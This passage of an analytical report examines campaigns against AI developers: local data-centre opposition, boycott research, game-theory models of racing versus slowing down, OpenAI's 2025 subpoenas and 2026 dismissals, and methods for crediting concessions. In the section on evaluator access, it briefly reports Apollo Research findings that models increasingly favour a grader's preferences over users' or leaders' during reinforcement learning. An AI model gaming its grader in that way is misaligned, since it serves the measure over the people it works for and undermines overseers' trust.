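Campaigns by people who live near a proposed data centre can succeed without a promise from the company, because the developer usually needs permits that a local government can refuse. Like the petitions to attorneys general, these campaigns rely on public officials to stop a private project.

Data Center Watch, a project of the AI intelligence firm 10a Labs, publishes the best-known count, which includes projects that opponents only delayed. Heatmap Pro, another research service, counts only cancellations and found 25 in 2025, up from six the year before, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). McLaren's *Data center cancellations double* (2026) cites the firm Relae's count of 16 cancellations in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier.

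| Period | Who counted | What they counted | Projects | Planned investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 48 | $156 billion |
| 2025 | Heatmap Pro | Cancelled | At least 25 | Not given |
| January to March 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | Data Center Watch | Blocked or delayed | About 45 | $68 billion |
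| July to September 2026 | Relae | Cancelled | 16 | $64 billion |

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) called its first-quarter total the largest on record, and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) gives the second-quarter figures. The dollar amounts overstate opponents' power, because a delayed project may still go ahead and a developer can take a rejected one to another county. Data Center Watch also sells detailed reports on this opposition, so it benefits when developers worry about the opposition. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) notes that shortages of power and grid equipment were also delaying data centres.

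Opponents defeated 16 projects in Relae's count. Local governments formally denied seven and stopped four more with zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five.

On 3 November 2026, voters also favoured restricting data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved five complete bans and 12 partial ones. That July, New York became the first state to pause environmental permits for the largest new data centres, for up to a year.

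Local opposition does not always stop a project. Fortune (2026) reported that Saline, Michigan, voted against a $16 billion data centre, but construction began weeks later. The developer, which was building for OpenAI and Oracle, had sued, and the township settled. In return, the township got about $14 million for fire services, farmland preservation and other local needs, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the project's cost.

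Larger companies have started to make offers before anyone sues. In January 2026 Microsoft promised to pay enough for electricity to cover the cost of serving its data centres, to replenish more water than they use and not to ask towns for property tax breaks. The following month, Anthropic said it would pay for the grid upgrades its data centres need and cover the price increases they cause for other electricity customers. Bisnow's *'Playing Catch-Up'* describes how some developers now check local opinion before choosing a site, to avoid places with entrenched opposition.

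These offers address bills, water and land use, which are what most neighbours complain about. They don't change how a company trains or tests its models. A town that accepts the money has no further reason to use its leverage, so people worried about AI itself cannot count on local allies to hold out for safety conditions.

The national effect is still modest. The projects that Heatmap Pro counted as cancelled in 2025 would have used 4.7 gigawatts, about 4% of the 106 gigawatts that BloombergNEF analysts expected American data centres to need by 2035. But moving a project elsewhere is getting harder. When Google proposed a data centre in Hermantown, Minnesota, the neighbouring city of Superior, Wisconsin, banned new ones for a year. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists Superior among several local governments that acted before any developer had applied to build in their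 area.

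## Where campaigners' leverage over AI developers comes from

AI developers are in some ways easier for campaigners to hurt than most companies, because they rely on a small pool of researchers and have promised to serve humanity. But many critics want them to slow down, and a company that does so alone could lose its place in the industry.

### When companies give in

The sociologist Brayden King studied 133 boycotts from 1990 to 2005 that national American newspapers covered. They targeted 177 companies, and about a quarter of the boycotts won a concession, according to the Kellogg School of Management. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) proposes that boycotts threaten a company's reputation as well as its income, and that much of the threat comes through the media.

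CorpComms Magazine's *It's time to talk to the activists* (2021) reports that shoppers rarely changed what they bought, even when they publicly supported a boycott, and that sales did not slump. Investors did react, and share prices fell by an average of 0.5% after a boycott was announced and by 0.7% for each day that national coverage continued. King found that companies were more likely to concede when coverage was heavy, especially if their reputation or sales had already suffered. A boycott with few participants can therefore succeed if the press keeps covering it. The success rate of one in four is too high for boycotts in general, because most never reach a national newspaper.

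King and another sociologist, Sarah Soule, found that protests also affect share prices. They examined 342 protests against listed companies that The New York Times reported between 1962 and 1990. Over the 26 days around a protest, the company's shares did about 1% worse than expected from the market's movements. The gap shrank to 0.4% when they left out cases where other company news might explain the fall. Share prices fell more after protests about workers or consumers than after protests about other issues, and falls were larger when the article was longer. The size of the protest made no clear difference. Companies that the press already covered heavily lost less, perhaps because investors learned little from the protest. This last finding is discouraging for campaigners against OpenAI, which is in the news every day.

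In later work, King found that the most successful boycotts usually concentrate on one prominent company. But the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research reports that, because so many companies now face boycotts, he thinks some might do better to wait for attention to move on. Boycotts can also damage a company's political connections. The research described in Corporations and Health Watch's *Blacklisted Businesses* found that politicians returned a larger share of a company's campaign contributions after a boycott.

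### AI developers, egg buyers and oil companies

The table compares a frontier AI developer with the targets of two older kinds of campaign.

| | Frontier AI developer | Supermarket that buys eggs | Oil company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | Chatbot users can leave easily; business customers less so | Shoppers can go to a competitor | Drivers rarely choose fuel by producer |
| Staff | Scarce researchers whom rivals want | Easier to replace | Skilled, but rarely organised against the main business |
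| Investors | Needs vast sums, but founders or a foundation may control the votes | Usually ordinary shareholders | Large funds can replace directors |
| Suppliers | A few chip and cloud companies | Many egg producers | Many contractors and lenders |
| Permits | Needed for data centres | Rarely an issue for eggs | Needed for wells and pipelines |
| Legal form | OpenAI has a charity in control; Anthropic has a public purpose | Usually an ordinary company | Usually an ordinary company |
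| Government backing | Strong, because of the military and competition with China | Weak | Strong, because of energy supply |
| Public image | Promises to benefit humanity | Wants families to trust its food | Often poor already |
| Cost of agreeing | Low for a safety report, possibly its lead for a slowdown | About 19 cents more per dozen in production costs | Much of its income, if it must produce less oil |

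### Researchers and customers

When a senior AI researcher resigns, the company loses a person who is hard to replace, and a rival often gains one. This leverage helped Google's staff end the company's work on Project Maven. The threat of resignation is weaker when rivals also do what the researcher objects to. After OpenAI, Google and xAI had all accepted the Pentagon's terms, a researcher who objected had few leading companies left to join.

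Researchers may also lose this leverage as AI does more of their work. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that progress had accelerated mainly because AI was getting better at building the next generation of AI. The more research AI can do, the less a resignation hurts the company. Resigning also removes a critic from the company, so the staff who remain may object less.

QuitGPT concentrated on individual users, who can change chatbots in minutes but each bring in little revenue. A bank that has built its customer service around one company's model must rewrite and test its software before it can leave. Campaigners will find the bank harder to win over than a subscriber, but it spends far more and has its own reasons to want evidence that the model is safe. The Pentagon has put more pressure on an AI developer than any other customer has, in trying to get Anthropic to drop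 restrictions.

### Suppliers and investors

Most developers depend on Nvidia for chips and on a few cloud companies for computing power. A supplier that refused to serve a developer could do more damage than a million cancelled subscriptions. Campaigners could therefore gain a lot by making these suppliers secondary targets, but the suppliers earn more when AI companies grow, and some are also investors. Microsoft sells computing power to OpenAI and owns a large part of it, and Amazon and Google both supply and invest in Anthropic. Home Depot, by contrast, could stop buying from a logging company without losing an investment in it.

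Investors who only provide money have a similar conflict. SoftBank, for example, used its leverage over OpenAI to support the restructuring.

### Officials and legal form

OpenAI's charitable purpose gave two attorneys general the power to obstruct its restructuring. Anthropic's public purpose gives leverage mainly to its shareholders, who can sue over it. Google, Meta and Microsoft are ordinary companies, so campaigners have to rely on laws that apply to any business, such as consumer protection law. A company that binds itself to a public mission therefore gives its critics more leverage than one that doesn't, which could discourage other companies from making such commitments.

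Local governments can refuse permits for data centres, but the neighbours who object are seldom asking for safer AI.

National governments often protect AI companies from pressure. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) notes that the companies have competed with the approval of a White House that does not want the US to lose its lead over China. That support can weaken before an election. In September 2026, legislators urged the Speaker to keep the House in session to deal with AI, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

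### Why a company won't slow down alone

In *Pacing the Frontier*, AI company employees wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A simple game illustrates the problem. Companies A and B each choose whether to slow down or race. The invented numbers represent each company's total expected gain, after allowing for the harm it would suffer in an accident.

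| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 8 |
| A races | A 8, B 1 | A 5, B 5 |

If B slows, A gets 6 by slowing and 8 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by slowing and 5 by racing. A is better off racing in both cases, and so is B. They both race and get 5 each, although each would have got 6 if both had slowed.

Suppose campaigners can lower a company's payoff from racing by 3 points through resignations, bad publicity and investigations. If campaigners target only A, B still races. A then gets 1 point by slowing and 2 by racing, so it races too. A harsher campaign that lowered A's payoff from racing by 5 points would make A slow down, but B would then get 8 points and take the lead.

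If campaigners impose the 3-point cost on both companies, the game changes:

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A slows | A 6, B 6 | A 1, B 5 |
| A races | A 5, B 1 | A 2, B 2 |

Each company now prefers to slow if the other slows (6 rather than 5), but still prefers to race if the other races (2 rather than 1). The campaign has made a joint slowdown possible, but whether it happens depends on what each company expects the other to do.

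Cage-free campaigners rarely faced this problem. A supermarket that stops buying caged eggs might lose 1 point to a competitor that still sells them, so a threat worth 3 points would persuade it whatever the competitor did. Campaigners could therefore win over companies one at a time. An AI company that publishes a safety report is in a similar position, which helps explain why campaigners have had more success with demands for disclosure.

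### Conditional and simultaneous promises

A company can avoid the worst result by making its promise conditional: "We will slow down if our rival makes the same promise, and otherwise we will race." In the first game, with no campaign, each company gets 6 if both make this promise. If only one does, both race and get 5, so a company loses nothing by making the promise and gains a point if its rival joins. An unconditional promise could leave it with 1. Michaël Trazzi asked Google DeepMind for a conditional promise during his 2025 hunger strike.

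The promise works only if each company can tell whether the other is keeping it, since a company that secretly races would get 8 instead of 6. Suppose these are gains per quarter and both companies race permanently once one discovers the other cheating. Compared with keeping the promise, the cheater gets 2 more points each quarter until discovery and 1 fewer each quarter afterwards. If discovery takes one quarter, the cheater loses what it gained within two more quarters, but if discovery takes a year, losing it takes two more years. A real company might get so far ahead in that year that it never lost its advantage.

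*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a more detailed model, in which two profit-seeking firms can change speed at any time. When the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety work, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, both race. At intermediate risk, either racing or restraint can be stable, as in the second table, and at high risk only restraint can. Faster progress on safety makes restraint easier to sustain, while a delay before rivals can see a firm's new capabilities makes it harder. The last result supports the demand for embedded evaluators, who can see models before release. But the model assumes that firms know how large the risk is, and real companies disagree about that.

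People may also respond more to their rivals than to danger. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a two-player game in which they repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Choosing unsafe development more often raised a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Players chose it about equally often under the 60% and 90% maximums. They were more likely to choose it after an opponent had done so, and players who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original hypotheses had failed, so the findings need another test. The results still suggest that frightening executives about AI will not be enough to make them develop it safely if a rival is pulling ahead.

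AI companies have begun to act together. Berkowitz recounts that on 12 September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, SpaceX, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all endorsed a slower pace of AI development within nine hours. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. Altman said OpenAI did not need an antitrust exemption to work on safety, while Amodei wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Both can be right, because sharing safety work raises fewer antitrust problems than agreeing to slow down. By mid-September OpenAI had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, according to *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (Kitson, 2026).

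*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in December to hire external auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December. They also agreed to have minimum standards for technical safety controls by the end of January. Because all six accepted the same deadlines, none had to act before the others. The commitments are voluntary, set no date for the auditors to finish, and do not limit how fast anyone develops AI.

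A law could make every American developer slow down at once. Amodei has proposed a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China.

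### When competition rewards caution

Rivalry can also help campaigners if customers and recruits prefer the safer company. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He says those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits had done so. Customers and the press sometimes have the same effect.

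Anthropic shows that a company can succeed with a reputation for caution. Karpf (2026), a critic of self-regulation, observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the commercial race and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. But its products may explain this success better than its reputation does. Claude's rise in the app rankings after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms is stronger evidence that caution attracts customers, though Anthropic says the refusal also cost it billions of dollars.

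In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects that Anthropic encourages its rivals to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead gives a company more influence over others but also accelerates the field. Mowshowitz also worries that recruits may praise a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about how much the practice matters.

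Customers and recruits can reward only the caution they can see, so a company may gain as much from looking safe as from being safe. Campaigners can reduce this problem by publishing rankings based on evidence, as Greenpeace did for data centres. But in the first game, a company whose rival was racing would need a reward of more than 4 points to slow down alone. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if its competitors did not, which suggests that it does not expect a reward that large.

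## How AI companies respond to critics

AI companies have made full, partial or symbolic concessions to critics, absorbed them, rebutted them in public and retaliated against them. People often disagree about which of these a company has done. In 2025 OpenAI sent legal demands to at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, and in October 2026 it fired three safety researchers. OpenAI called the demands routine and said the researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information. Many of the people affected thought OpenAI was punishing criticism.

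### Telling the responses apart

| Response | What the company does | How to recognise it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concession | Does what campaigners asked | The company gives up something it had wanted to keep | OpenAI released former staff from promises not to criticise it |
| Partial or symbolic concession | Meets the easiest part of the demand, or changes only its words | What campaigners cared about most stays the same | OpenAI reworded its Pentagon contract but kept the deal |
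| Absorption | Gives critics a job, a grant, an advisory role or access | Critics need the company's goodwill to continue their work | Evaluators work inside companies on the companies' terms |
| Public rebuttal | Disputes the criticism | The critic risks nothing except losing the argument | OpenAI denied breaking SB 53 |
| Retaliation | Makes critics pay for criticising | The company would have left the same person alone if they had kept quiet | OpenAI's old exit agreements put critics' equity at risk |

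A company can use several of these responses at once. In May 2025 OpenAI conceded on nonprofit control, and ten days later its lawyers attacked its critics. The industry's backers also fund political activity, including a committee with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation. In *OpenAI #15*, Mowshowitz links the committee to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz.

Retaliation is the hardest response to identify because it depends on motive. One sign is that the company spares people who did the same thing without criticising it. Another is that the company demands more from the critic than the stated purpose of the demand requires. Refusing to show the evidence to anyone neutral is also suspicious, though a company may have legal reasons to refuse. Google's dismissals over Project Nimbus are hard to classify for this reason.

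### Advisers and grants

OpenAI appointed a commission in April 2025 to advise it on its nonprofit's charitable work, about three months after California charities first asked the state's attorney general to act against the company. The members included the labour leader Dolores Huerta and Robert Ross, who had long run the California Endowment. That foundation was created through a health care conversion in the 1990s, the kind of deal the charities wanted California to repeat with OpenAI. The commission consulted hundreds of community groups and leaders and reported in July. OpenAI then created a $50 million fund for nonprofits, and by December its foundation had awarded $40.5 million to 208 of them.

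This was arguably real engagement. The advisers had reputations to protect, and they published their report. The grants were unrestricted, so recipients could spend them on work that OpenAI disliked. OpenAI also said that civic leaders had influenced its decision to keep the nonprofit in control.

However, OpenAI chose both the advisers and their subject. It asked them how the nonprofit should help people, while the charities were asking who should control the nonprofit's assets and what those assets were worth. The grants averaged about $195,000, a lot for a small community group, but the whole fund was about 0.04% of the nonprofit's $130 billion stake. Groups hoping for another grant have a reason to stay polite, although there is no evidence that any recipient softened its criticism. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation, which helped organise the charities, also doubted that OpenAI's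 nonprofit was independent of its business. "They're tied together, not just at the hips but at the ankles," she said, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the 130 billion OpenAI Foundation has other nonprofits on edge*.

A consultation is more convincing if it changes something the company wanted to keep. In *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025), Bell said her foundation had met OpenAI's representatives to ask about the restructuring, but they did not answer its questions. OpenAI later sent the foundation a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had boasted of its "listening sessions" with civil society, then sent legal demands after he organised an open letter with many of the same groups. The fund may do a lot of good as philanthropy, but it did little to address the charities' petition.

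### Hiring and access

OpenAI has also hired people from the organisations that test its models. Mikita Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, and Jasmine Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute. They were outside experts rather than opponents of the company, and they probably gained influence by joining it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, which she wrote with Korbak and Balesni, says she also coined the term "pacing", which *Pacing the Frontier* made popular. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* included 394 people who worked at OpenAI.

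But an employer can reassign its experts or close their team. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* counts that team, preparedness, as the third safety group OpenAI has broken up, after superalignment and AGI readiness. Hiring also takes experienced people away from the organisations that are supposed to check the company's work.

Independent evaluators still need AI companies to give them access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors on 22 September 2026, ten days after Altman promised them employee-like access. OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them. This is sensible for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but a company that chooses what assessors examine can also keep them away from subjects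 that would embarrass it.

Access has also given critics better evidence. MPR News reports that METR's findings on how fast Anthropic was speeding up its research led to calls for new regulation. Apollo Research had already worked with OpenAI on research showing that models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leaders as reinforcement learning progressed. Apollo's chief executive has since testified to the US Senate about misaligned AI. These groups still raise concerns publicly, but it is harder to know which questions they avoided to keep their access.

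### The 2025 subpoenas

OpenAI had some reason to investigate Musk's allies. In August 2025, the judge in Musk's lawsuit let OpenAI pursue its own claims against him (Malay Mail, 2025). OpenAI accused him of harassing the company, partly through his bid for it. A court filing that month showed that Musk had approached Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about financing the bid (Rogelberg, 2025, *Elon Musk tried to court Mark Zuckerberg*).

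The subpoenas went well beyond Musk and Meta. OpenAI sent Encode, which had three employees, nine requests, most of them about links to Musk, Zuckerberg or the bid. It also wanted:

- the name of everyone who had funded Encode, with amounts and dates;
- all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or structure;
- all documents and communications about SB 53, which Encode was supporting and California legislators were still debating.

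A sheriff's deputy served Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, with a separate subpoena at his home at dinnertime. OpenAI sent Johnston, then the Midas Project's only employee, two 15-page subpoenas, one for him and one for the group. The Midas Project had helped publish *The OpenAI Files*, a critical report based partly on confidential conversations with former OpenAI employees, so full compliance could have exposed its sources. OpenAI reportedly wanted documents from a third group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, about two other California bills, including one that might have blocked the company's restructuring.

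Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk without fully disclosing its funding. The other groups had also campaigned against the restructuring, and OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. Kwon argued that lawyers routinely first request "all" documents and then negotiate. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, although the company had lobbied against the bill. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the public should know whether the groups' funders own stakes in its competitors, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

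O'Leary's question is reasonable, and it had a factual basis for one recipient, the Future of Life Institute. Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and one of its founders, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. There was much less reason to suspect the Midas Project, which Johnston said had taken in less than $75,000 the previous year. Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and helped with the Not For Private Gain letter, said that Encode's brief already included funding information and that the Midas Project and two other recipients had filed no brief in Musk's case. The San Francisco Foundation had told OpenAI months earlier that it had no relationship with Musk.

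The court was also uneasy about OpenAI's search for evidence. A magistrate judge who had allowed OpenAI to investigate Musk's bid said they were reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery". On 29 August the court blocked further inquiries into the bid and Meta's role for the time being (Koenig, 2025, *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role*). The ruling did not decide whether OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits were proper.

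Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised the company's subpoenas to nonprofit critics "at what is possibly a risk to my whole career". He warned the company against becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He contrasted the episode with the exit agreements of 2024, when he felt the company had recognised its mistake and corrected it. This time Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas.

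The questions about Musk fit OpenAI's stated purpose, but the demands for everything about SB 53 and the restructuring do not. Encode refused to hand over its private communications, and Calvin said OpenAI never replied to Encode's objection. If OpenAI had badly needed the documents, it could have asked the court to enforce the subpoena. None of this proves that OpenAI's executives meant to intimidate anyone. The journalist Timothy Lee said he had never heard of a company behaving this way in 20 years of covering such cases, but he thought it plausible that OpenAI had hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Kwon's defence weakens this excuse, because he could have disowned the broadest demands and did not.

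The groups were harmed whatever the motive. Every insurer Johnston approached for legal cover turned him down, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said OpenAI could have shown good faith by offering to pay the nonprofits' legal fees.

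### The October 2026 dismissals

The press reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Balesni, Wang and Tomek Korbak. A week later, the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They wrote that their abrupt dismissals had made colleagues afraid to speak openly, and that OpenAI had punished conduct it had considered normal a month earlier.

OpenAI answered the next day that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). It said the breach of trust went beyond what the three researchers had disclosed and that it never fires people for raising concerns (AFP, 2026, *OpenAI denies firing researchers over AI safety warnings*). OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct involving several violations but gave no specifics (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy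 swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

| Researcher | Their account | What remains unestablished |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for METR in the Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he communicated with METR, which was his job | What he told METR, and whether a rule in force at the time forbade it |
| Balesni, who worked with other companies on keeping AI models monitorable | Senior leaders knew of and supported the work, and he removed sensitive details before sharing material | What he shared, and what the leaders had approved |
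| Wang, who helped to lead the safety case programme | She had authorised access to an executive's email, asked IT to end it, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes | Whether OpenAI's records support her account |

The three also denied leaking information for a press article about OpenAI's Astra model. They had heard rumours about a memo to the board, but said OpenAI had never raised it with them.

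The two accounts partly overlap. Wang accepts that she opened a message she should not have seen. Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI was still developing its policies during the investigation, so Korbak could have broken a rule while trying to follow it. OpenAI could therefore be right that the researchers broke rules, even if it would have forgiven other people, as they claim. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how OpenAI treated staff who had shared similar material.

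OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel records or the sensitive information. It could still show the evidence to a neutral reviewer, but by early December no independent party had published findings on the case. SB 53 might not protect Korbak even if his account is accurate, because METR is an outside evaluator.

The researchers feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals to end its work with METR or restrict evaluators' access. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November. Evaluators got much less access than Altman had promised, but there is no evidence that the dismissals were the reason.

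### Deterrence or publicity

The subpoenas brought OpenAI a lot of unwelcome attention. *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield* (Krietzberg, 2025) reports that Calvin waited until SB 53 was law before describing his experience in a post that went viral. The known recipients also kept working. The Midas Project and the California charities both made new complaints about OpenAI in 2026, and Calvin was calling for new regulation that November.

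However, this evidence comes from groups that decided to speak. A charity that heard about the subpoenas and dropped its plans to criticise OpenAI would probably never tell a reporter. Johnston thought the tactic might have worked on him if he had been less experienced. Former employees also had a new reason not to confide in small nonprofits, because OpenAI might demand the records. Even the publicity had a drawback for campaigners. Bell called the subpoenas "a bit of a distraction technique" because reporters were writing about them instead of the restructuring, which the attorneys general settled later that month.

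Fired researchers can also find a larger audience. In 2024 OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. About two months later Aschenbrenner published a widely read series of essays on the future of AI. International news agencies covered the 2026 letter within a day.

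The effect on current OpenAI employees is much less certain. Wang warned that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next, but the evidence that employees are afraid comes mainly from the three researchers, and no one has surveyed the staff. Employees are probably easier to deter than nonprofits, because a researcher who loses her job also loses the access that made her warnings valuable, while a nonprofit can publish a subpoena and keep working.

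## Which concessions can be credited to the campaigns

OpenAI restructured only once, so there is no control group to show what it would have done without the letters it received. Researchers who study single events can use process tracing or contribution analysis instead.

### Process tracing

Process tracing means following the chain of decisions that led to an outcome and working out what each possible explanation predicts at each step. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) describes four tests for weighing the evidence, which differ in whether failing rules out an explanation and whether passing confirms it.

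| Test | If the explanation passes | If it fails | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | Slightly more likely | Slightly less likely | OpenAI reversed its plan 18 days after Not For Private Gain's letter |
| Hoop | Survives, but unconfirmed | Ruled out | QuitGPT's protest at OpenAI came a day after the contract change, so it cannot have caused the change |
| Smoking gun | Confirmed | Somewhat less likely | A private message in which a director says the letter changed her mind |
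| Doubly decisive | Confirmed, and rivals ruled out | Ruled out | Complete board records of why the directors changed the plan |

The last two examples are hypothetical. Collier warns against applying the categories rigidly, because the strength of evidence depends on what else the researcher knows. In a 2019 addendum, he notes that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. For example, the attorneys general and the campaigners could both have influenced OpenAI.

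### Contribution analysis

John Mayne set out contribution analysis in a 1999 paper for Canada's auditor general (cited in *Causal Claims in Contribution Analysis*). In this method, evaluators describe the steps by which a programme should produce its results, then collect evidence on each step and on other influences on the results. They look for more evidence where their account is weakest, and revise the account.

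A programme is rarely the only cause of a result. Befani and Mayne's *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* treats it as part of a "causal package". The programme made a difference if the package was enough to produce the result but would not have been enough without the programme, even if some other package might have produced the same result.

Microsoft probably would not have cut off services to an Israeli intelligence unit without The Guardian's evidence, since staff protests had won no concessions before the newspaper published it. It is harder to tell whether the protests were also necessary, because Microsoft never faced the evidence without them.

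### Evidence worth looking for

Timing seldom proves that a campaign won a concession, though it can rule that out. The EyesOnOpenAI coalition, which first wrote to California Attorney General Bonta in January 2025, describes itself as a driving force behind his investigation of OpenAI. But in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (California Department of Justice, October 2025), Bonta said his office had been investigating for a year and a half, which would put the start in spring 2024. He may have been speaking loosely, since OpenAI had not yet announced a plan then, but his statement weakens the coalition's claim.

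A company's own explanation is weak evidence if it would have said the same thing anyway. Befani and Mayne make this point about people with a stake in a project, who are likely to praise it whether or not it worked. OpenAI credited the attorneys general for its reversal at a time when it needed their approval. It also credited "civic leaders", which may have meant the advisers it had appointed itself rather than the petitioners. In its May 2025 letter to Bonta, OpenAI said it had consulted civic leaders, while accusing the petitioners of "serious misconceptions".

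Explanations that embarrass the company are more convincing, such as Microsoft's admission that The Guardian's sources knew things it did not.

Internal documents are even better evidence, because people often write them before they have a reason to claim or deny credit. Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made some of these documents public, along with testimony from the company's leaders. Kate Hairsine, covering the trial for Deutsche Welle, wrote that the February 2025 takeover offer from Musk's consortium surprised OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor. This confirms that the board received the offer, but it doesn't show that the offer led the board to keep the nonprofit in control.

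Similar companies that campaigners did not target are the closest thing to a control group. If they made the same change at the same time, they and the targeted company may all have been responding to a new law or a shift in the market. But no other frontier developer is controlled by a charity, so OpenAI's restructuring has no close match. Companies also learn from each other's troubles. Anthropic stopped enforcing some of its own non-disparagement terms soon after the press exposed OpenAI's. A simple comparison of the two would suggest that the pressure on OpenAI had no effect, when it may have changed both companies.

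A match between what campaigners asked for and what they got is stronger evidence of their influence when the wording is unusual. Befani (2020), in *Diagnostic evaluation and Bayesian Updating*, imagines an organisation whose report may have influenced another institution's strategy. She assigns a 50% chance to the two documents broadly agreeing without any influence, so broad agreement is weak evidence. She assigns only a 5% chance to them sharing large amounts of identical text without any influence.

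### Common mistakes

It is easy to mistake what a company promises for what it does. In September 2026, Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like" access, but two months later OpenAI gave them much less.

People also tend to credit a concession to whoever spoke last. The limits on Grok's image tools came before Bonta's demand to xAI, but anyone who didn't know the dates could easily conclude that the demand had caused them.

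Ignoring failed campaigns makes pressure look more effective than it is. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* asked them to reject a plan to give OpenAI's nonprofit a $100 billion stake in the business. The attorneys general let OpenAI proceed with a nonprofit stake of about $130 billion. A list of what campaigners won from the restructuring would leave this request out.

Campaigners could get too little credit if early concessions are overlooked. Carrefour promised to stop buying caged eggs before any protesters appeared at its shops. Similarly, an AI company that gives in at a private meeting may never mention the meeting.

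Befani warns that evaluators who favour an explanation look harder for evidence that supports it, and forget other groups that made similar demands. She recommends testing several explanations and replacing broad claims with narrow ones. The claim that campaigners influenced OpenAI is too vague to test, but the attorneys general's correspondence could confirm or refute the claim that Not For Private Gain's May letter led them to demand a clause that puts the mission first. BetterEvaluation's *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* describes how evaluators used a related method on a campaign for universal health care in Ghana.

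### A worked example: the letters and nonprofit control

Bayes' rule is a way to update a probability when new evidence arrives. The question here is whether OpenAI would have kept its nonprofit in control in May 2025 without the campaigners' April letters. The percentages below are illustrative, and another person could reasonably choose different ones.

Our starting estimate is a 60% chance that OpenAI would have kept nonprofit control without the letters, because Jennings was already reviewing the plan and Musk was already suing. The other 40% is the chance that the letters were needed, whether they influenced OpenAI directly or through the attorneys general.

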